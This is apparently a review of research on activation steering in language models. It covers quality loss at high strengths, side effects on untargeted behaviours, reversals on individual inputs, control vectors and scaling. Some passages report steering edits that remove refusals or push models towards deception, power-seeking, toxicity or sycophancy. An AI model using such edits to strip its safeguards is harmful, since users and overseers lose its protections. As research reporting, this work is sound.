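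The remaining option is to have another language model judge the text, usually on a scale from 0 to 2. Macocco and colleagues checked their judge against their own ratings of 1,200 texts. Agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 for whether the concept was present, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Many of the disagreements arose because the judge, unlike the humans, accepted replies that merely elaborated on the instruction, such as a definition of the word "belief" in response to "Explain a belief".

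### How damage grows with strength

As strength increases, the concept first becomes more prominent in the text, but eventually the text degrades and the combined score for concept and quality falls. In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this degradation over an unusually wide range of strengths in Gemma 2 2B. They compared four kinds of vector: the difference in means, a single autoencoder feature, a vector optimised to activate a single feature, and their own method, FGAA. FGAA takes the difference in means between autoencoder features, discards features that are active on too many texts, and builds a vector intended to activate the rest.

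Each vector was scaled to length 1, multiplied by a strength of up to 300, and added at layer 12. For all four methods, perplexity on web text began to rise at a strength of about 40. Accuracy on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro stayed close to normal at strengths below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers by then.

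The product of the behaviour and coherence scores, which ranges from 0 to 1, was 0.47 for FGAA in this model and 0.22 for the difference in means, but perplexity started to rise at about the same steering strength for both. A better vector therefore seems to produce more of the intended effect at a given strength, without letting the model be steered more strongly before it loses fluency.

The threshold of 40 is specific to the model. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, also used directions of length 1, and chose the strongest push just before perplexity and repetition rose sharply. This was 30 to 35 in Gemma 2 2B, close to Soo and colleagues' threshold, but only 2 to 2.5 in Llama 3.1 8B.

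Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the shape of the curve with a simplified model, in which the log-probabilities of the next token depend linearly on the activation, apart from a shared constant. Adding $\alpha$ times the difference in means then changes the probability of a token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)},$$

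where $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after texts with the concept minus the average after texts without it. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \bar M_\alpha,$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ over the model's current predictions. This average rises with $\alpha$. A token therefore gains probability until the average overtakes its own $M$, and loses probability after that. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining.

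Suppose a model is about to describe a meal, has three words to choose from, and we steer it towards praise:

| Next word | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "okay" | 0 | 80% | 29% | 2% | under 1% |
| "good" | 2 | 19% | 51% | 25% | 4% |
| "superb" | 4 | 1% | 20% | 73% | 95% |

At a strength of 1, the description is more positive and the wording still varies. At 3, the model outputs "superb" almost every time, and if the same thing happens at every token, the text becomes repetitive.

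The formula also shows why weak edits do little damage relative to the shift they produce. For small $\alpha$, the divergence from the original predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\operatorname{Var}(M)$, while the log-odds between two words shift in proportion to $\alpha$. Halving a weak edit therefore halves the intended shift but cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

This theory treats a concept as a fixed set of words and leaves out the layers between the edit and the output, so it can predict only the general shape. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that shape in the eleven language models they tested. Most token probabilities rose to a peak and then fell as the edit grew stronger, and the loss on neutral web text formed a U around zero strength. The theory also predicts that the peak comes at a different strength for each prompt, so any fixed strength will be too weak for some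 prompts and too strong for others.

Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they had text from Qwen 2.5 7B scored by a judge. As strength increased, the concept score tended to rise while instruction following and fluency fell, so the combined score peaked at a moderate strength. The pattern was clearest for broad goals. For exact goals, such as including a particular word, the concept score often stayed low even after the text got worse.

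### SteerScope

Comparing two methods at one strength each can be misleading, because one may be applied more strongly than the other. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore tested every adjustable method at a range of strengths. Their test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the text expresses the concept, 11 measure side effects, and the other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the amount and choice of training data.

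The 11 side-effect metrics include judged fluency and relevance, MMLU, mathematics, language understanding, exact instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. Yang and colleagues express each loss as a share of that metric's range and average the 11 results, so a composite of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They used 500 concepts, but only 50 of these for the metrics that take more resources to compute.

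On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing larger composite side effects. A-PSR came closest. This is Heyman and Vandeputte's method of imitating a prompt, which learns how strongly to steer at each token and edits every layer. It raised the concept score, on a 0-to-2 scale, by 1.20 points in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

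The table shows part of this trade-off for 50 concepts in the 9B model. Each figure is the change in score from the unedited model, with scores on a scale from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
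| Prompt | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The difference in means achieved less than half of the prompt's effect and lost about ten times as much relevance. A-PSR did much better. It beat the prompt on AxBench's combined score, with a gain of 1.18 compared with 1.03, because that score covers only the concept, relevance and fluency. But it fell behind the prompt in both models when it had 24 training texts per concept instead of 144.

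The result for prompting doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. In more than 99.8% of draws, no method did when all weightings were equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. But the prompt doesn't beat A-PSR on both measures either, since A-PSR has a stronger effect. Someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt gives may reasonably accept A-PSR's worse side effects.

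The comparison may be unfair to simple vectors in the 2B model. Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer edits at layer 20, which is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model. In AxBench, the difference in means worked better at layer 10 of the 2B model than at layer 20. This doesn't affect A-PSR.

When prompts were in unfamiliar languages, the edits mostly kept their intended effect but had worse side effects. In the 2B model, 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. In the 9B model, 14 of 15 reduced relevance more and 10 reduced fluency more. The difference in means worsened most in the 2B model, where its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. A strength tuned on English prompts may therefore be too high for other languages, which fits the prediction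 that the best strength depends on the prompt.

Very weak edits sometimes improved a benchmark score. Soo and colleagues saw a small rise on MMLU-Pro for three of their four methods and suggested that a little noise may help the model. They used only ten questions per subject category, so the rise could also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues saw similar gains on MMLU in the 2B model. When they reversed the sign of the vectors, some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses, which random noise wouldn't explain.

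All these relevance and fluency scores come from the judge model that AxBench used. In an earlier check with five human raters, the judge's scores correlated with the humans' at 0.58, about as well as the humans' scores correlated with each other (0.57). That agreement is good enough for averages over hundreds of concepts, but small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and removal

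SteerScope covers only adding concepts to instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues also tested removing concepts, and they included base models. They used four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version: Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. For insertion, they used 60 concepts, such as "carrot" and "doctor", and unrelated prompts, such as "Describe a place". They generated 1,000 texts for each combination of model, method and concept.

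Macocco and colleagues compared three activation methods with a plain prompt and with light fine-tuning on 400 sentences per concept. The methods were contrastive activation addition, Li and colleagues' edit to attention heads, and Linear AcT, which fits a linear map from the activations of texts without the concept to those of texts with it.

In the base models, the activation methods that inserted the concept greatly reduced fluency and instruction following, mostly by making the text repetitive. Contrastive activation addition had the best balance of the three. With the same methods, the instruction-tuned models stayed fluent and followed the prompt, but their concept scores were barely higher than those of the unedited model.

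This resistance can't apply to every activation edit, because RePS vectors raised the concept score by 1.39 out of 2 in SteerScope's models, which were also instruction-tuned. The methods Macocco and colleagues chose may have been too weak at the settings they used. Testing both versions of each model across the full range of edit strengths would settle this. Macocco and colleagues recommend searching for the best settings for each model. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that settings found on a base model will work on its instruction-tuned version.

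Prompting and fine-tuning inserted concepts better than the activation methods, and with more fluent text. The removal task was to keep a model from writing toxic text in response to prompts designed to provoke it, and here all three activation methods did better, often by a wide margin. A likely reason is that the provocation can counteract an instruction to be polite in the same prompt, while an activation edit is applied regardless of what the prompt contains.

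Eshraghi and colleagues also found that activation edits can reduce toxicity more than prompting. Their prompt, the best of several they tried, was a long list of strict rules. In both of their models, steering half of the tokens or fewer was still more effective than this prompt.

Toxicity is the only concept either study tried to remove, and Macocco and colleagues didn't try to optimise their prompts. So the evidence favours activation edits for removing toxicity, but leaves open whether the same holds for other concepts.

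### Ways to reduce the damage

One remedy is to restore each activation to its original length after adding the vector. This assumes that a concept depends on an activation's direction, so the extra length is unnecessary. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this assumption in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they scaled every activation to the same length, probes detected concepts about as well as before. Length alone was almost useless for detecting them.

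But restoring the exact length turned out not to be the best choice for strong edits. Aparin and Gaintseva set the cosine between the activation and the concept direction $u$ to a chosen value $\gamma$, and the new length to $\beta$ times the old one:

$$h' = \beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,\big(\gamma\, u + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\big),$$

where $v$ is the direction of the rest of the activation, at right angles to $u$. With $\beta = 1$, this restores the length exactly. At their highest strength, $\gamma = 0.7$, a length of 1.2 times the original always gave the lowest perplexity. Letting the activation grow reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. Since 1.2 was the largest value they tried, the best one may be higher still.

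They suggest that a strongly steered activation needs extra length to hold everything other than the concept. If an activation starts at right angles to $u$, an edit with $\gamma = 0.7$ and $\beta = 1$ shrinks the part other than the concept to 71% of its original size, and $\beta = 1.2$ raises this to 86%. However, $\beta$ scales the concept by the same factor, so the concept's share of the activation stays the same. As with plain addition, the extra length only reduces the relative contribution of later layers, and it isn't clear why this helps.

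Clamping limits the edit's strength. After adding the vector, Eshraghi and colleagues keep the activation's component along the concept direction between 0 and 40. They also restore the activation's length exactly and use a repetition penalty, which makes words the model has already used less likely. In Gemma 2 2B, the three methods together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repeated word sequences to about a third. The drop in perplexity isn't just due to more repetitive text, because repetition also fell.

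Eshraghi and colleagues didn't test the three remedies separately, so this experiment doesn't show how much clamping or restoring the length contributes. The repetition penalty directly targets one of the two measures. They also argue that, because the steering is identical in both conditions, the intended effect doesn't suffer, but clamping is designed to weaken the strongest pushes.

Their main proposal is to steer fewer tokens. For each token, the program edits the activation with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered, so steering fewer tokens preserves more fluency.

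Instead of skipping tokens, one could steer every token more gently. Eshraghi and colleagues held the strength fixed in their main comparison, so it doesn't show which approach is better. They also found that the best strength rises as the share of tokens steered falls, and they describe the two as interchangeable ways to get the same effect. Skipping tokens may therefore do little more than reduce the total amount of steering.

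### Does removing cost less than adding?

Eshraghi and colleagues' experiments come closest to a direct comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, they reduced toxicity and added fear with similar strengths (35 and 30) while varying the share of tokens they steered:

| Probability of steering a token | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
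| 70% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 90% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half of the tokens achieved 90% of the largest reduction in toxicity but only 43% of the largest increase in fear. Since damage grows with the share of tokens steered, removing toxicity should reduce fluency less than adding fear does. Part of the difference is probably because toxicity can't fall below zero, so steering more tokens soon adds little. The comparison is also between two different concepts, and the table doesn't include fluency.

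None of these studies measures how much fluency, knowledge or instruction following is lost when the same concept is added and removed with equal effect. Macocco and colleagues' fluency scores come from the insertion task, so they don't show how much fluency was lost in the better removal of toxicity. Removal can reduce fluency. *CircuitSteer* compares methods for reducing unwanted behaviours in two models on four datasets. Every method except the paper's own failed in at least one case, because it either pushed perplexity outside the accepted range or had almost no effect.

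The damage from removing a concept also depends on the operation. On neutral text, subtracting a small amount of the concept should do about as much damage as adding the same amount, whereas ablation changes almost nothing if the text has little of the concept. This may be why neutralising race and gender only slightly reduced MMLU accuracy in most of Karvonen and Marks's models, while erasing part of speech did so much damage.

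## Changes in other behaviours, and edits that fail or backfire

An edit can greatly change behaviours it was not meant to affect, even when the model still writes fluently and keeps its benchmark scores. An edit that works well on average can also have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many inputs.

### Spillover across 67 behaviours

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper's list of 67 behaviours includes empathy, asking clarifying questions, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests.

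For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept it only if it reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 vectors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured the behaviours that had no working vector, since other vectors could affect them.

A behaviour can change only in situations where it might appear, so the test prompts covered six situations, including angry customers, buggy code and requests that might be harmful. For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which the text stayed coherent. They picked five strengths in that range and, at each one, generated four answers to each of 96 prompts. A judge model then scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

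The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour $i$ and a column for each measured behaviour $j$. An entry $M_{ij}$ is the slope of the score against the strength, averaged over prompts. With $w_i$ for the width of the range of strengths, the total change in score is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}.$$

This compares the strongest negative edit with the strongest positive one, so adding the vector alone would cause roughly half of the change.

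Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector for explaining policies raised initiative by 1.09 points, and the vector for minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points.

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Many vectors make the model either give more suggestions, examples and explanation or answer more tersely. Answer length explains at most 19% of the effects, so the pattern isn't just a result of the judge scoring long answers higher. About half of the significant effects stay largely the same when this pattern is removed.

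The effects are often asymmetric. In 18–26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

These results all depend on the judge model. A second judge model ranked the answers almost identically, but the human check was weak. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours, and the ratings met the preset standard of agreement for only four.

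In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) found spillover into more consequential behaviours. They used five methods to remove refusals, reduce bias or reduce hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested behaviours they hadn't targeted. Removing refusals worsened judgements of commonsense morality by up to 26%. Reducing hallucination shifted political views by between 25% to the right and 28% to the left, depending on the model. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring certain brands, got worse by up to 76%. Their standard setup had already discarded every edit that caused an average divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, so limiting side effects on neutral text doesn't rule out large changes elsewhere.

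### Why overlapping directions don't explain it

The obvious explanation for spillover is that concept directions overlap. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), for example, activations along the coordination and power directions have a correlation of 0.87, so steering along one also moves the activation along the other. The paper's remedy is to make the directions orthogonal before steering.

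Overlap between directions predicts side effects poorly. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects on behaviours not used in the fit. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not correlate positively with the change in refusals.

Part of the reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. It also compares two steering directions, while a side effect depends on how a push along one direction changes whatever the model uses to produce the other behaviour. Suppose we steer two behaviours with $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (1, 1)$, and the amount of each behaviour in the output depends on the activation through $r_A = (1, -2)$ and $r_B = (1, 1)$. Each vector increases its own behaviour, by 1 and 2. But

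$$v_A^\top r_B = 1, \qquad v_B^\top r_A = -1,$$

so A increases B while B decreases A, although the cosine between the vectors is 0.71 either way. Making the vectors orthogonal doesn't help. If we remove the part of $v_B$ that lies along $v_A$, we get $(0, 1)$, which lowers A by 2 instead of 1.

Ong and colleagues' forecast uses the same idea. They train a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour on ordinary, unsteered answers, and fit a linear map $W$ from the layer they edit to a layer four or five further on. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

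$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j.$$

This forecast got the sign right 68–78% of the time for the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got the sign right 66–75% of the time on its own largest predictions, and the difference could be due to chance. The forecast has a clearer advantage over cosine similarity in ranking all of a vector's side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working vector.

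The size of a side effect is harder to forecast. It depends mostly on the measured behaviour, because some behaviours shift under almost any edit. Picking five likely side effects by each behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors puts 42–54% of the picks among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. But measuring that average requires steering the model many times. The forecast's largest predictions also included only about a fifth of the largest actual effects, so it can help choose what to test first but can't replace testing.

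### Inputs on which the edit works in reverse

Early papers mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they measured how the log-odds of the target answer over the other answer changed with the multiplier.

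For every behaviour, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on some questions, and for several behaviours it did so on almost half the questions. An average can hide these reversals. If a vector raises the log-odds by 3 on 60 questions and lowers them by 1 on the other 40, the average is still a gain of 1.4.

The answer format caused part of the problem. In the training examples, the target answer was labelled A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No", but the vectors still worked better when the target was one particular letter or word. Which letter or word worked better depended on the behaviour. In some datasets this bias explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

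The behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in the other. When Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompts, the vectors usually still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by their activations. In the most common type, which made up 30–90% of failures, the activation had a negative component along the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts. A simpler possibility is that the edit was too small. For example, adding 3 to a component of −4 still leaves it negative. Since no fixed strength suits every input, *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026)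 tries to use the activations to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether an edit will succeed.

### Which vectors are reliable

Braun used 36 of Tan and colleagues' datasets to study why edits change some behaviours more reliably than others in Llama 2 7B Chat. The edits pushed the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Two properties of the training activations predicted these differences.

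One is how well the individual pairs agree with the vector, measured by the average cosine between each pair's difference and the difference in means. In the earlier example, half of the pair differences were $(3, 1)$ and half were $(-3, 1)$. Their average, $(0, 1)$, has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, so it describes no single pair well. The other property is how far apart the two classes are along the vector, relative to their scatter:

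$$d' = \frac{|m_1 - m_0|}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average positions of the two classes along the vector, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are their standard deviations. Behaviours with better agreement or a higher $d'$ had larger effects and fewer reversals. Both numbers are cheap to compute because they need no steering.

However, the prompt format can inflate the agreement between pairs. When Braun added an instruction to the training prompts and left out the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets. Yet these vectors didn't steer clearly better than the others, probably because every pair then contains the same contrast between two instructions, which raises the agreement even if the pairs don't represent the behaviour consistently. Agreement is therefore best compared between behaviours in the same format. Braun also tested only one old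 model, and only on multiple-choice questions.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested free text instead. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting a Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
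| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. The pattern is striking, but the data don't fully support this explanation. If a prompt can make the same model talk like Marie Curie, the model has the knowledge, and steering's constant push just fails to bring out the right piece of it at the right moment. However, the paper is inconsistent about which Llama model it prompted. Bas and Novak also edited only one layer, and the steered answers scored 44 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones, so better settings might narrow the gap.

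Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the success of steering ($r = -0.045$). This seems to contradict Braun, but the two studies measured both separation and success differently. Bas and Novak measured separation as the difference between averages, whereas Braun's $d'$ divides that difference by the scatter. They also compared separation with the final score, which depends partly on how much of the behaviour the model shows without steering, while Braun used the change that steering caused.

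More training examples did help in one respect. For a vegan persona, vectors from larger datasets tolerated stronger steering before quality collapsed.

### Would any push have done the same?

Adding a large enough vector in any direction changes what a model writes, so researchers test whether an effect comes from the concept by repeating the edit with control vectors of the same length. The simplest control is a random direction. Yang and colleagues use a more closely matched control, made by shuffling which training texts are labelled as having the concept and then computing the difference in means as usual. A third option is a vector that works for an unrelated concept.

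Some vectors clearly outperform random ones. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a vector for using analogies raised the combined score of Gemma 2 9B from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. The difference can also be small. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports 65.87 on a set of multilingual maths problems with the right language vectors and 62.43 with random ones.

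Random directions can also change a model's behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a random direction lowered the measured behaviour in an OLMo model by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The intended direction still had a much larger effect, with results 23.7 and 33.9 points higher than the random direction's. *Steering the Language Axis* found that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift from Chinese towards English, and recommends comparing a vector's effect with the model's general sensitivity to being pushed. By contrast, Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, though they checked just six cases.

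*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that learns a separate steering strength for each context. Random directions rarely steered the model at a fixed strength, but they could with learned strengths. When other parts of an edit are trained, its success is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the concept.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. The task was translating English to Spanish for Llama 3.1 8B and putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then added a vector meant to restore the task. This vector was the average output of a few attention heads (one in Llama) when the examples were correct.

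In the table, a score of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means it helped as much as replacing the last token's activation at every later layer with the one from the correct prompt. Within each model, all directions have the same length.

| Direction added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the task | 0.824 | 0.544 |
| Change caused by correct examples, same prompt | −0.101 | 0.612 |
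| Change caused by correct examples, average of other prompts | 0.085 | 0.613 |
| Vector for a different task | −0.028 | 0.665 |
| Random direction | −0.316 | 0.175 |

Llama responded only to the right vector, while Qwen responded at least as strongly to three others. Two of these come from the right task, so their success isn't very surprising, but the third comes from a different task and shouldn't have worked at all. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the right vector, so it may not be better. If a random direction had been the only control, the Qwen vector would have looked specific to its task, since its 0.544 is far above the random direction's 0.175.

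A random direction is an easy control to beat because it has almost no component along any direction the model uses. A vector for another task is a much harder control because the later layers do respond to it.

The vectors were also 26 times as long as the typical change caused by correct examples in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the effects fell to 0.017 and 0.007.

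The task, layer and strength also differed, so the result doesn't show that Qwen models are less selective than Llama models. In another experiment in the same paper, a fine-tuned Qwen model kept track of a changing state, and editing a small part of its activation made the next step follow the edited state 80–91% of the time. Control edits with the same number of dimensions did so about 2% of the time, although they weren't matched for length.

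### What to measure before trusting an edit

Users should first measure the edit's effect on each input, using new prompts that resemble the intended use, and report the share of inputs that moved the wrong way alongside the average. If the model samples its answers, each prompt needs several runs with and without the edit, or chance differences will look like reversals. Even if none of 100 prompts shows a reversal, the true reversal rate could still be about 3%, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$.

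The next tests should cover other behaviours, chosen by how much harm a change in them would do. Refusals should be tested even if the edited direction has a low cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The prompts also need to give each behaviour a chance to appear, so tests of a customer service model should include messages from angry customers as well as neutral questions.

The controls should include several random directions and at least one working vector for an unrelated concept, all with the same length as the real vector and applied at the same layer and tokens. One random direction isn't enough to measure the model's background sensitivity. A vector no better than random would beat all $k$ random directions with probability $1/(k+1)$, so it takes 19 of them to reach the usual 5% threshold.

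These checks all need to be run at the strength the user plans to apply, because a vector that changes only the intended behaviour at one strength can disrupt other behaviours at a different strength. They also need to be repeated for every new model, including when the vector comes from a smaller or larger one.

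## Whether the same method works in small and large models

Researchers have repeated the same few methods in models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, finding a fresh direction in each one. This table lists the main methods they have tried in the most common families:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Adding a concept | Removing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1 | – | INLP, mean projection, LEACE |
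| GPT-2 | 0.12–1.5 | Prompt pair, difference in means, autoencoder features | INLP, RLACE |
| Pythia | 0.07–12 | Difference in means, autoencoder features | LEACE, SAL |
| Llama | 1–70 | Difference in means, probes, attention-head edits, trained vectors, rotation | LEACE, SAL (up to 30) |
| Gemma | 1–27 | Difference in means, probes, autoencoder features, trained vectors, rotation | Shift to the midpoint |
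| Qwen | 0.6–72 | Difference in means, probes, trained vectors, rotation | Steering away from toxicity |
| OLMo | 1–32 | Difference in means, probes | – |
| Mistral | 7–24 | Difference in means | Shift to the midpoint, INLP, RLACE |
| Phi | 3.8–14 | Difference in means | – |

The evidence covers few very small or very large models. Pythia 70M and a 9-million-parameter GPT are almost the only models below 100 million parameters. The GPT is one of eleven models Taimeskhanov and colleagues used to test their theory of steering strength. No model in the table has more than 72 billion parameters, although Llama 3 has a version with 405 billion. Proprietary models are missing because outsiders can't edit their activations. Anthropic has found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* notes, but hasn't disclosed the model's size.

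Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are also rare in this research. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tested one, Qwen3 30B-A3B, and raised its accuracy on three question sets by 1.2 to 4.4 points.

Almost all comparisons between model sizes test adding a concept rather than removing one. In one exception, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from seven models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The damage grew with model size in LLaMA but not in Pythia.

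### Studies that disagree

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering gets weaker as models get larger. They steered refusal in Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, adding a difference-in-means vector at one layer at a time and measuring how much the answers to multiple-choice questions changed. They then fitted a curve to the largest change in each model:

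$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $x$ is the parameter count in billions. This formula gives peaks of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, so nearly all of the decline happens between 7B and 13B. A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three declining points, so the good fit is no evidence of a scaling law. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after the edit.

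One of the same researchers also worked on a study of Llama 3 that got a different result. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered the 8B and 70B Instruct models towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as power-seeking. On multiple-choice questions, steering increased the 8B model's target answers at multipliers up to 2 and the 70B model's at multipliers up to 6. Both models reached the same peak in target answers, and the 70B curve looked like the 8B curve spread over a wider range of multipliers.

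In free text, the vectors made no clear difference to behaviour at either size, but the 8B model lost coherence much faster than the 70B model as the multiplier grew. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering, but their results on MMLU, a knowledge test, suggest the opposite. At a multiplier of 2, vectors made from 89 examples raised the 8B model's score by 3.7% and lowered the 70B model's by 8.4%.

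*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that more concepts become steerable as models grow. It tested 23 concepts in five Pythia models, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia:

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Steerable" concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability (points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

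But the paper counts a concept as steerable if applying the model's output matrix to the activations gives the right answer on more than 10% of prompts at one or more layers. This test involves no steering, and a model that doesn't know the answers will rarely pass it, so the count may rise mostly because larger models know more of the answers. The second row shows the effect of the vectors themselves, which more than tripled between the smallest and largest models, but all of that increase came between 160M and 410M.

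Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that steering generally worked better in OLMo 2 7B than in OLMo 2 32B. They steered both models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source text. They found each direction in four ways: the difference in means, the same vector scaled to length 1, logistic regression and a nonlinear classifier. Their score combined how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, how coherent they were and how varied their vocabulary was. The 7B model scored significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method, and the 32B model in 2. They caution that this result may hold only for OLMo.

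The nonlinear classifier comes from *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), whose results favour large models. According to UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*, the group went on to steer 512 concepts in models including Llama and DeepSeek, and observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Their method chooses a strength for each concept and model, which makes the comparison fairer than using one strength everywhere. But newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so the observation doesn't isolate the effect of size.

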